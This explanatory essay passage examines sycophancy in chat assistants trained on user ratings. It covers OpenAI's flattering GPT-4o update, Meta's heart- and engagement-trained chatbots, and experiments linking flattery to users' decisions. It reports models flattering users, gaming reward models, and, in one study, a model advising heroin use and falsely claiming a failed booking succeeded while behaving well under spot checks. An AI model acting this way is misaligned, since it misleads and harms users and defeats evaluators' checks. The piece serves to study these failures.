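Training had rewarded answers that earned a thumbs up, and the A/B test then counted the same kind of rating. If training worked at all, the new version would do well on that measure, whether its answers had become more useful or just more flattering.

A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose staff think it equally likely that an update is helpful or merely flattering, and either kind would pass the A/B test 90% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the update is helpful is

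(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 50%

which is where they started. If a merely flattering update would pass some other test only 30% of the time, passing that test would raise the chance to 75%.

The A/B test showed that real users liked the answers, which a high reward during training can't guarantee. It also measured side-by-side preferences and return visits, and OpenAI doesn't say it trained the update on either. But flattery could raise all three measures, so the good results weren't independent reasons to launch. A better check would have measured something flattery can't improve, such as whether users who asked ChatGPT about a bad plan then spotted its flaw.

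Users can't easily tell from a single answer whether they deserve the praise. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes some people who checked by pretending to be someone else, or by giving the same prompt to Claude or Gemini, which criticized work that ChatGPT had praised. An ordinary user in an A/B test has little reason to run such checks.

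It is less clear why the public reaction was so different from the test. In its first account, OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully consider how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Perhaps users enjoy compliments at first but tire of them with repetition, in which case a longer A/B test might have caught the problem. But the loudest complaints came from people who post about AI online, and OpenAI hasn't published average ratings from the days after the release. If most users still liked the update, a longer test would only have made the company more confident in it.

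### What OpenAI knows about the cause

OpenAI has first-hand knowledge of the dates, the checks and the launch decision, but it is more tentative about the cause. It calls its explanation an "early assessment" and says that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are firmer, reporting that teams inside the company found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The most direct test would be to retrain the same model without the thumbs reward and compare the two, but neither OpenAI's accounts nor the Times investigation mentions such a test.

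The new reward may not explain all of the sycophancy. The March version was already sycophantic before OpenAI added the reward. In its first account, OpenAI also wrote that it teaches its models with signals such as thumbs-up ratings, as if this were routine, so it isn't clear exactly what changed in April. Willison was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used the ratings this way before.

Outside researchers can study the question in open models whose makers release copies from several stages of training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures sycophancy at every released stage of several small models. As its title suggests, preference data may not be the cause. But these models are very different from ChatGPT, and only OpenAI can compare the training stages of GPT-4o.

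### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and many users were upset. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose author said GPT-4o had helped them through "some of the darkest periods of my life." Within days, Altman promised to bring the model back.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day, although a newer model was the default and users had to select GPT-4o manually. Small (2026) reports that more than 21,000 people signed a petition to save it, and that one woman told the BBC she was in tears over the "death" of her AI husband.

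These people didn't necessarily want the April update back, since it had lasted only a few days. Some told OpenAI that they relied on GPT-4o for creative work or liked its warmth, and a model can be warm without agreeing with everything. But their attachment isn't evidence that the model was good for them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases don't show how often this happens or how much sycophancy contributed, but some of these users had been using ChatGPT for hours every day.

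The backlash put commercial pressure on OpenAI. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer new version wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI says that feedback from GPT-4o's fans directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic the assistant sounds.

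### What OpenAI changed

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block a launch over problems with a model's behavior, even when A/B test results look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some updates early.

In *Introducing GPT‑5* (August 2025), OpenAI reports that sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6% on prompts designed to provoke them. The rates in ordinary conversations are presumably lower. OpenAI also acknowledges that reducing sycophancy can reduce user satisfaction. A company that is serious about doing so will sometimes have to release a version that users like less.

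The same month, *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) said that OpenAI cares more about whether people have done what they came for than about time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. But OpenAI still tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it reasons that people come back to a product that is useful. The test of HH suggests that they may also come back to one that flatters them.

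OpenAI's more recent safety reports cover sycophancy itself less. The contents pages of the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and the August report on *GPT-5.6* (2026) list no separate sycophancy evaluation, though the company may run one without publishing it. Both reports include tests in which a simulated user spends a long conversation trying to get the model to encourage emotional reliance. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an improvement over GPT-5.6 on these tests.

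The GPT-5.6 report describes another conflict between offline and online results. The new model did significantly worse than its predecessor on a simulated self-harm test, with 90.1% of its messages complying with policy, down from 96.7%. OpenAI released it anyway, partly because it had seen no increase in undesirable responses in online experiments. This is better evidence than whether users liked the answers, because staff were counting the harm they were worried about. But serious cases are rare, so a short experiment could easily miss a small increase.

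In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. The April 2025 update had already shown that a written rule against sycophancy isn't enough unless models are also tested for it.

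Outsiders have asked for more information. Georgetown Law (2025) proposed independent audits and public disclosures. In June 2026, New York's attorney general demanded documents on how OpenAI keeps users engaged and on its models' sycophancy, according to *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices* (Ynetnews).

### Whether to train on thumbs-up data

Some critics wanted OpenAI to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training reward and keep them only for assessing models. A thumbs up doesn't record why the user gave it, so an answer that corrected a user's mistake can earn the same reward as one that praised the mistake. Training a model on these ratings also makes them much less useful for assessing it.

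OpenAI hasn't gone that far. It says it "changed how we use feedback" but doesn't say what changed. GPT-5 launched with a router, a component that chooses which model answers. OpenAI trained the router on users' preferences, on when they switched models, and on measured correctness.

Some of this feedback is worth keeping. OpenAI points out that a thumbs down usually means something went wrong, and users often know things that a paid annotator doesn't, such as whether the code ran. Dropping the signal wouldn't remove every source of sycophancy, because annotators may like flattery too. Experts told Fortune (2025) that fully solving the problem would take larger changes to how companies develop and train models. But Nie and colleagues at Meta found thumbs ratings and similar signals too noisy to be the main reward, so there is reason to give them only a small weight.

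User feedback can also help without serving as a reward. OpenAI now tests new models on conversations in which users reported a factual error, to check whether the new answers are accurate. On these, GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but it made more claims, so its answers contained an error only 3% less often. Users' complaints determine which conversations are tested, but flattering the user doesn't improve the score. This method works less well for advice about a business plan or a quarrel, where OpenAI would first have to decide what counts as a good answer.

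A complete ban on rewards based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings seems hard to justify, because OpenAI hasn't shown how much of the sycophancy came from them. The case for a separate sycophancy test that can block a release is much stronger, because the test would have been useful in April 2025 whether the cause was the thumbs reward, the memory feature or something already present in March.

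## Two Meta projects that trained chat models on user behavior

OpenAI hasn't published a comparison of GPT-4o with and without the reward for users' ratings, but Meta has published something close to one. Han and colleagues trained three versions of an assistant that differed only in the weight they gave to heart reactions, then tried them on users. Nie and colleagues worked on the AI characters that people chat with for fun, and went through fifteen versions in about a year looking for changes that made people chat more. Although both teams built on Llama 3 models, which are far weaker than today's best, they described their failures in unusual detail.

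### Users or annotators

Han and colleagues doubt that annotators share users' goals. They also object that researchers write the annotators' guidelines, so the model learns the researchers' idea of a good answer. They think this matters more as the number of users grows.

The argument is strongest for social chat. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) had outsiders rate transcripts of conversations with recommendation chatbots. The outsiders' combined ratings were moderately reliable for accuracy and usefulness, but much less so for rapport and for how human the chatbot seemed. Language models can't fully replace users' own reactions either. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 26 models could predict how users of a Chinese assistant had reacted to its answers. The best model,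 Claude Opus 4.7, was right 75% of the time but identified only 62% of the answers that users had reacted badly to.

However, very few users press feedback buttons. In 40,000 of the sessions that Hong and colleagues examined, users pressed the dislike button 65 times and repeated their question more than 10,000 times. A company that counted only dislikes would miss nearly all of its users' frustration. The users who do press such buttons are also self-selected, as *Who's in Charge?* (2026) notes about thumbs ratings of Anthropic's Claude, and they may mostly rate unusually good or bad answers.

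Users can also reward answers that harm them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained models on ratings from users simulated by language models. One model told a chef who had survived an overdose to take a little heroin before an important night. Another learned to tell users it had booked their table when the booking system had failed, because they gave their ratings before they could find out. Even when only 2% of the simulated users would reward harmful advice, the model learned to recognize them and behaved well with everyone else, so an average rating or a spot check would have looked fine. Because the users were simulated and the researchers chose situations where they expected harmful behavior, the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often.

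*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) helps sort out the disagreement by distinguishing three reasons a developer might follow people's judgments. They may be applying the developer's own standards, they may have evidence about something, or they may have the authority to decide. A heart is good evidence that someone liked an answer, but weak evidence that the answer was true or helped them later. A user seems to have the authority to decide how chatty her own assistant should be, but this kind of training changes the assistant for everyone. Coyne thinks raters can have authority over that only if they are a random or representative group, which people who leave hearts are not.

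Users are therefore the better judges of tone and of whether they got what they asked for, but they have no special advantage in judging facts or long-term effects. Han and colleagues followed roughly this division, keeping annotators' judgments of helpfulness and safety and adding users' hearts.

### Why Meta chose hearts

Han and colleagues wanted a reaction that was common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and related to long-term satisfaction. Heart reactions are rare, but the heavy traffic produced enough of them.

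To check whether these reactions were linked to long-term satisfaction, the researchers looked at whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day, adjusting for how much each person had used the assistant that day. A rise of ten percentage points in a user's rate of giving hearts went with 8% higher odds of staying. The same rise went with 5% higher odds for thumbs up and 7% lower odds for thumbs down.

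Suppose 30% of new users stay. Raising the odds by 8% gives

0.30 / 0.70 × 1.08 = 0.463, and 0.463 / 1.463 = 31.6%

so the share who stay rises by less than two points. Ten percentage points is also an enormous difference in a reaction that only one message in a thousand receives. And the link may not be causal, because people who like the assistant from the start are likely both to leave hearts and to come back.

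The team then trained a reward model to predict hearts from an answer and up to ten turns of the conversation. Given one answer that had earned a heart and one that hadn't, the model scored the hearted one higher 85% of the time. The team had worried that isolated reactions would be much harder to learn from than choices between two answers to the same question. To test this, they took a public collection of such pairs and threw away one answer from each. A reward model trained on the remaining answers was only about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer. The form of the feedback was therefore a fairly small problem, less serious than what people use hearts for.

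### Three weights on the heart reward

All three versions had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In the A/B test, each version answered about a million prompts.

| | No heart reward | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart reactions from users | Baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | Baseline | −4% | −16% |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
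| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Replies ending in a follow-up question | Baseline | About half as many | About half as many |

The 28% increase was small in absolute terms, from about 1,000 to 1,280 hearts per million answers. Its 95% confidence interval is 19% to 37%, and the interval for the 9.7% increase is 0.7% to 19%. These calculations treat every message as independent, but one user can leave many hearts, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. After correcting for this, the larger increase would still be clearly distinguishable from zero, but the smaller one might not be.

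The percentages for helpfulness are hard to interpret because only differences between scores matter in the Bradley–Terry formula, so the same drop could be 4% or 40% depending on where the scale starts. The average score fell from 1.53 to 1.46 with the lower weight on hearts and to 1.28 with the higher one. Putting these differences into the formula suggests that annotators would prefer the new answer to the baseline's roughly 48% of the time with the lower weight, which is a barely noticeable loss, and 44% of the time with the higher weight, which is a real loss.

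Most of the extra hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The assistant became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but its answers stayed about the same length. Someone who wants company may well be better off with a warmer assistant. But Han and colleagues found that their reward model did poorly at separating factual answers from false ones, and concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style.

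### Why farewells earned hearts

A user leaves a heart only if she likes the answer and also bothers to react. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) treats user feedback in this way, which amounts to

chance of a heart = chance of liking the answer × chance of reacting if she likes it

Suppose 80% of users like an explanation in the middle of a conversation and 80% like the goodbye at the end. If one in a thousand satisfied users taps a heart on the explanation and two in a thousand tap one on the goodbye, the goodbye gets twice as many hearts, even though users like both equally. The rates differ because people who are leaving have a moment to tap a heart, while people in the middle of a task go on to type their next message.

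In Meta's data, messages containing "bye" were about twice as likely as average to get a heart. The reward model learned this association, and chat models trained with it said goodbye in conversations that weren't over. One version answered a user's greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat. When another user typed gibberish, the version with the highest weight on hearts said goodbye repeatedly.

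Training for hearts also discouraged follow-up questions for the same reason, because users answer a question with a reply instead of a heart. In one example, a user said that the day was going badly. The baseline ended by asking what was on the user's mind, while the answer with the higher heart score ended with a list of resources. This bias would be especially bad for teaching. An assistant that asks the algebra student what she could subtract from both sides would probably get fewer hearts than one that solves the equation for her and ends with a warm goodbye.

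Han and colleagues saw repeated goodbyes only with the higher weight and describe the lower weight as a healthy balance. But the lower weight still taught the assistant to end conversations. It nearly tripled the share of replies with "bye" and halved the follow-up questions.

The farewells also can't explain most of the extra hearts. If replies with "bye" stayed twice as likely to get a heart, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by only about 2%. The rest of the 28% increase must have come from other changes, such as the more cheerful tone. Engineers can count and remove goodbyes much more easily than they can decide how much cheerfulness is too much.

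### What the 0.95 correlation covers

Before training these versions, the team tested the reward model on ten earlier versions. They ran each one on the same 10,000 prompts, averaged the reward model's predicted chance of a heart, and compared that average with the change in hearts when users got that version. The correlation was 0.95. They suggest using this average to block updates that would lower user satisfaction, alongside separate checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

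The correlation is between predicted hearts and later hearts, so it doesn't show that models with higher scores were better for their users. If people gave more hearts to flattery, an accurate reward model would give flattering models higher scores.

Nobody had trained those ten models to earn hearts, and predictions often become less accurate once a model is trained to raise the predicted score. Here they seem to have stayed accurate. The average predicted score rose by 18% and 33% for the two heart-trained versions, and the actual increases in hearts, 9.7% and 28%, were within the margin of error of those predictions. Users left more hearts, as predicted, but the assistant still got worse at asking questions and recognizing when a conversation was over.

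Han and colleagues don't report whether users of the heart-trained versions came back more often. This would have been an obvious check, since they chose hearts partly because of the link with retention.

### How Meta improved its AI characters

Nie and colleagues call their process CharacterFlywheel. Seven versions preceded the public launch in July 2024, and eight followed it. Each version went through the same cycle:

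1. *Collecting.* Staff gather conversations from users and internal testers, remove private or unsafe material, and let no character supply more than 3% of the sample. Annotators compare pairs of replies and choose the more engaging one.
2. *Scoring.* Engineers fit reward models to the annotators' choices, and smaller models to user signals such as thumbs up.
3. *Training.* The chat model learns from the highest-scoring replies to recent prompts, and reinforcement learning then pushes its scores up further.
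4. *Testing.* Versions that pass the offline checks go into a seven-day A/B test.

The team had to repeat the cycle because the reward models went out of date quickly. One trained on data up to September 2024 predicted annotators' choices in October's live chats only 50% of the time, no better than chance. Adding October's data raised this to 64%. Fresh prompts also helped, as a chat model trained on the latest conversations got 10.6% more engagement depth than one trained on older ones.

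*Engagement breadth* measures how regularly people use the characters, and *engagement depth* how much they do when they use them:

breadth = average share of days on which a user was active, counting everyone in the group

depth = total activity (such as messages sent) / number of users with any activity

Suppose 10 of the 100 people in the control group chat every day for a week and send 40 messages each. Breadth is 10% and depth is 40. Of the 100 people given the new model, 10 do the same, and 5 others chat on just one day and send 10 messages each. Breadth rises to 10.7%, but depth falls to 450 / 15 = 30, although nobody chatted less. Conversely, a model that put off casual users could raise depth without anyone sending more messages. Because depth leaves out people who never chatted, it isn't an intention-to-treat comparison and needs to be read together with breadth.

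### Gains after the public launch

The table shows the A/B results with their 95% margins. The last two columns give the reward model's win rate, which is how often it scored the new version's reply above the old one's.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% (±1.3) | +3.5% (±4.4) | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% (±1.0) | +1.4% (±4.5) | 53.6% | 59.4% |
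| 10 | +2.1% (±1.2) | +3.8% (±3.5) | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% (±1.0) | +18.2% (±2.5) | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.1% (±0.4) | −2.9% (±2.7) | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% (±0.6) | +19.4% (±2.3) | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% (±2.4) | +11.2% (±3.9) | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% (±0.5) | +5.0% (±1.0) | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues write that seven of the eight versions improved both measures, but in these figures only six did, and only four of those improved both by more than chance could easily explain. The overall trend is still clearly upward. If every gain had lasted and each version had replaced the one before, the combined gain would be about 21% in breadth and 74% in depth. The tests lasted one week, which is too short to show whether the gains lasted, since people may chat more with a new version simply because it is new.

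Some of the increase came from new features. Version 9 could draw pictures on request, which raised breadth by 1.7%, about as much as the version's total gain. In version 10 the characters began sending pictures unprompted, which was the main source of that version's gain.

Some of the changes almost certainly helped users as well. The characters had often answered Hindi speakers in English, and the team cut this failure from 75% to 1.5% on a set of difficult examples. Endlessly repetitive replies became 58% less common. Between versions 2 and 8, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. A company that tracks engagement has good reason to fix such faults, because people stop using a chatbot that doesn't answer in their language.

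### The failure of version 12

Version 12 looked like the best update so far on user traffic, where the reward model scored its replies higher 70.7% of the time. On conversations with internal testers, the figure was 43.7%. In the A/B test, breadth didn't change and depth fell by 2.9%, slightly more than the margin of error.

The team blames *overfitting*, which here means that the chat model had learned quirks of the reward model. Training reinforces replies that score highly, including some that do so only because the reward model is wrong about them. Stronger optimization makes these replies more common. The internal conversations revealed the problem because the quirks didn't carry over to them.

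This failure differs from the farewells because version 12's reward model mispredicted what would engage people, and the A/B test exposed the mistake within a week. The heart model correctly predicted what would earn hearts, so an A/B test that counted hearts made the result look like a success. More user testing of the same kind protects a company against mistakes like version 12's, but not against problems like the farewells.

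Afterwards, Nie and colleagues decided to keep win rates below 65%, and ideally around 60%, and to treat a large gap between win rates on user and internal traffic as a warning. They say versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit, but version 14 won 68.1% of comparisons on user traffic. It also had the largest gain in breadth. Version 11, which won 66.5%, had also done very well. A strict limit would therefore have blocked two of the best updates along with version 12, the bad one. The gap looks more useful, since it was 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other version. Either rule could still be wrong, because there was only one failure to learn from.

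### Four biases in user signals

In a small study, the models that predicted whether users would give a thumbs up or continue the conversation mostly favored the same versions as the annotators' reward model. This isn't surprising, because the annotators were judging how engaging the replies were. The team still judged user signals unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, and gave four reasons.

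The clearest bias in thumbs-up feedback is toward the ends of conversations, a bias that had already appeared with heart reactions. Users tend to give a thumbs up as they leave, when the chatbot is thanking them or wishing them good night. Nie and colleagues connect this bias with the flattery in the GPT-4o update.

Feedback also comes late. If a character asks a useful question and gives a good answer two turns later, only the answer gets the thumbs up. The reward model then scores long answers higher than questions, even when the question made the answer good.

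The other two biases make the signal less informative about the reply itself. Romantic role-play and image requests attract very different mixes of thumbs up and thumbs down, so a reward model can predict ratings well from the topic without assessing the quality of the reply. A user in a good mood may also approve of whatever comes next, so the model can predict ratings well from the mood of earlier messages.

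Rewarding continued conversation avoids the bias toward goodbyes that rewarding hearts can create, but it can make a chatbot more controversial and less friendly. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) had an older Meta chatbot write 20 replies at a time and picked the one most likely to get a response. Controversial replies rose from 17% to 24.5% and unfriendly ones from 9% to 12.5%, possibly because annoyed people write back. Picking replies that were likely to get a joyful response of at least five words cut controversial replies to 8.5% and unfriendly ones to 6%.

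Nie and colleagues used the predictions of thumbs up and continued conversation only as extra scores for choosing which replies to train on. This limits the harm from biases in the feedback, because the model learns to imitate replies that also did well on other scores and isn't optimized freely for thumbs up. The biases remain, since a cheerful goodbye still has an advantage when two replies are otherwise equal.

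They also monitor superficial features such as length, lists and emojis. In one experiment, the team removed all emojis from replies before scoring them, so that using emojis couldn't raise the model's reward. The average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training, because the model was imitating emojis from earlier in the conversations. Since changing the reward alone isn't enough, they now clean up the prompts as well.

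### What neither project measured

Both teams tested their models thoroughly, but neither reports testing how the models affected users. Nie and colleagues found, for example, that version 7 solved 50.5% of problems on a standard mathematics test, compared with 68% for the ordinary Llama model of the same size. They don't report whether users felt less lonely, slept less, saw more or less of their friends, or acted on bad advice. Han and colleagues measured heart reactions and used a helpfulness score that predicts annotators' preferences.

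Meta built its characters for entertainment, social connection and well-being, so a test of learning would be the wrong check for most of these conversations. Wanting to come back is part of the benefit of entertainment, which makes engagement a better measure here than it is for Duolingo, which had to revise its own measure several times. Engagement is a less reliable measure of social connection and well-being, because a lonely person might chat for hours and feel worse.

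Researchers can measure those outcomes, and the results so far are mixed. *CoMPASS* (2026) cites studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did, and others that link attachment to a chatbot with emotional dependence or lower well-being. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users over time and found that heavier use predicted lower well-being later, through continued use. The associations were tiny, with coefficients of about −0.02 to −0.03, and participants chose how much to chat, so unhappiness may have led to the heavy use.

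A more recent project came closer to measuring benefit. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained Ash, a mental health chatbot, on a weighted mix of 26 predicted user behaviors, including gaining an insight and committing to a change as well as coming back. In simulations, rewarding only users' agreement achieved 95% of the mix's improvement in predicted retention, so the two approaches would have looked almost the same on retention alone. But when only agreement was rewarded, users wrote shorter messages and revealed less about themselves.

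The team then tested the mix on real users for three weeks, with about 6,700 people in each group. The share who returned after a week rose by 2.6 percentage points, and users expressed more insight and more positive feelings. But Zhu and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone became less depressed, because too few people fill in repeated questionnaires. They cite earlier evidence that people who use Ash more improve more, but this is a correlation among people who chose how much to use it. Holt found the same weakness in the results for heavy users of mathematics software.

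## Experiments comparing users' ratings of AI answers with the effects on users

Unlike the two Meta teams, other researchers have recorded both how much people like an assistant's answers and something else, such as whether the answers are correct or what people decide after reading them. Most of these experiments change the assistant's behavior with written instructions rather than by training on feedback, so they can show which behavior users would rate higher, but not how far a company's training would push a model in that direction.

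### Advice about real quarrels

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested 11 widely used models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The consensus on the forum was that all of these writers were in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

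The researchers then studied how such answers affect people by asking 800 US participants to discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight turns. They randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what the person had done. The endorsing version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial assistants do. Afterwards, participants answered questions on seven-point scales.

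| Rating after the conversation | Endorsing chatbot compared with disapproving one (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Quality of the answers | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
| Trust in the chatbot's ability | +0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.45 (0.22 to 0.68) |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |
| Belief that they had been in the right | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
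| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

A company would pick the endorsing version whether it judged the two by quality, trust or return visits. But users of that version were less willing to apologize, try to improve the situation or change their own behavior, scoring about 10% lower (roughly 4.4 points instead of 4.9).

In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes and read a single reply. The endorsing reply lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by 28% and 21%. Neither a warm, human-like tone nor telling people whether a human or an AI had written the reply clearly changed this effect, although people trusted the reply less when they thought an AI had written it. Participants often called the endorsing chatbot "objective" or "fair", so a company couldn't rely on users to report that an assistant was biased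 toward them.

None of these experiments had a neutral chatbot, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. We therefore can't tell whether endorsement made people less willing to apologize or disapproval made them more willing. Being less willing to apologize also may not always be worse. The chatbot heard only one side of each real quarrel, and some participants may have had nothing to apologize for. The imagined disputes are clearer, because the Reddit forum had judged the person to be in the wrong.

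### What intentions show about conduct

Participants in the live chats said what they were willing to do, but the researchers didn't check what they did afterward. Intentions are still informative, because someone who sees no reason to apologize probably won't. But people put off apologies they mean to make, and a friend may talk them into one they had ruled out. So a half-point difference on a scale can't be converted into a number of apologies or mended friendships.

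Cheng and colleagues also analyzed letters that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. About 75% of people who had received disapproving replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsing ones. The letters are a little closer to actual behavior than ratings are, because writing an apology takes more effort than choosing a number on a scale. However, the analysis was exploratory, and people who had only imagined a dispute had nobody to send the letter to.

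### Three weeks of conversations

A longer experiment found that people's feelings about their relationships changed, without a matching change in how they spent their time. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. The researchers chose situations where the person might be acting unwisely, so that uncritical support could do some harm.

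Participants who used the sycophantic chatbot found it more helpful and felt better understood than those who used the neutral one. But they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 SD). They also came closer to treating the chatbot as equal to friends and family for advice. The groups didn't differ in emotional well-being or in how much time they reported spending with other people.

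The loss of satisfaction is small, and the researchers had preregistered satisfaction as an exploratory measure. All of these outcomes are self-reported. The neutral chatbot was unusual because a second model removed any validating language from its replies. The experiment ended when the conversations did, so nobody knows whether the effect faded afterwards.

Cheng's experiments had no neutral group, but a separate study of 1,099 people by Ibrahim and colleagues did. After a single conversation about a conflict, people who had talked to a sycophantic chatbot didn't blame the other person more than those who had talked to a neutral one, and they were just as ready to consider the other person's perspective. Part of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore come from disapproving replies that made people more willing to apologize. This is only a possibility, because the two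 teams asked different questions.

In another of their studies, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6% of them. These people tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. A company that recorded only which chatbot people chose would not see this difference in their reasons.

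### Decisions and emails that researchers could score

Users' ratings matched the benefit to them in an experiment on a very different kind of advice. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave about 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of thirty, such as estimating a tax bill, dividing savings or sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either without help, after a few minutes with an ordinary chatbot, or after a few minutes with one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

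Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, and 62% of the arguments it raised favored the user's leaning. Yet it made people's choices less extreme. Without a chatbot, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up about 1.03 SD apart, and the ordinary chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22 SD. The other 38% of its arguments seem to have included points that people had overlooked. The more sycophantic chatbot had no clear effect on the gap. On tasks with a correct answer, people using the ordinary chatbot made errors that were 0.12 SD smaller than without AI.

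Users rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the ordinary one on five-point scales. These differences are tiny, but anyone choosing by ratings would have picked the ordinary version, which seemed to give better help. Users' confidence would have been a worse guide, because the more sycophantic version raised it more while apparently reducing errors less. The difference in errors wasn't always statistically significant.

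The result surprised specialists. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% expected a sycophantic chatbot to make choices more extreme. But the tasks, such as dividing $2 between today and next week, involved small sums and put little pride at stake. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm in matters close to people's identity. A quarrel with a sister is one example.

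*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) found a clear difference in ratings but no detectable difference in benefit to users. The study compared an ordinary version of one model with three versions given special instructions. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, and the other two were sycophantic to different degrees. When a simulated user repeatedly pressed for a wrong answer, the objective version ended up correct 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60% and the most sycophantic one 9%.

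In discussions of public policy with 200 people, the objective version scored 0.78 points lower than the ordinary one for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust, on five-point scales. Another 198 people used the four versions to improve their own emails. An AI grader, which didn't know who had used which version, scored the emails from 0 to 5. After adjustment for the quality of the first drafts, emails revised with the objective version scored 0.03 points higher than those revised with the ordinary one (confidence interval −0.13 to 0.18). The average email improved by only 0.30 points, so the experiment could have missed a worthwhile advantage.

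This experiment can't show that anyone preferred a worse answer, because different people supplied the ratings and the emails, and the accuracy figures come from separate tests. Naveed and Fain also can't say whether people disliked the objective version's disagreement or the way it was expressed.

These studies suggest that ratings don't keep rising as an assistant becomes more agreeable. Users gave lower ratings to chatbots that challenged or disapproved of them, but neither Conlon and Schwardmann nor Naveed and Fain found that users preferred more sycophancy than an ordinary assistant already offers. If that is right, user ratings may do more to stop companies from reducing sycophancy than to make them increase it. The GPT-4o update is a reason for caution, because users in OpenAI's A/B test seemed to like the more flattering model.

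### Programmers' estimates of the time they saved

Users can also misjudge a concrete benefit such as time saved. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. The trial included 16 experienced programmers working on large open-source projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

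Before the trial, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had reduced their time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

The programmers recorded their own working times, so the measured result also depends partly on self-report. But each report covered only how long one task took, and the researchers could check it against screen recordings. The estimate at the end was much harder because the programmers had to imagine how long the same work would have taken without AI. They were reasonably good at judging which tasks would take longest, as their forecasts for tasks with AI had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times. Their mistake was therefore mainly about the effect of AI.

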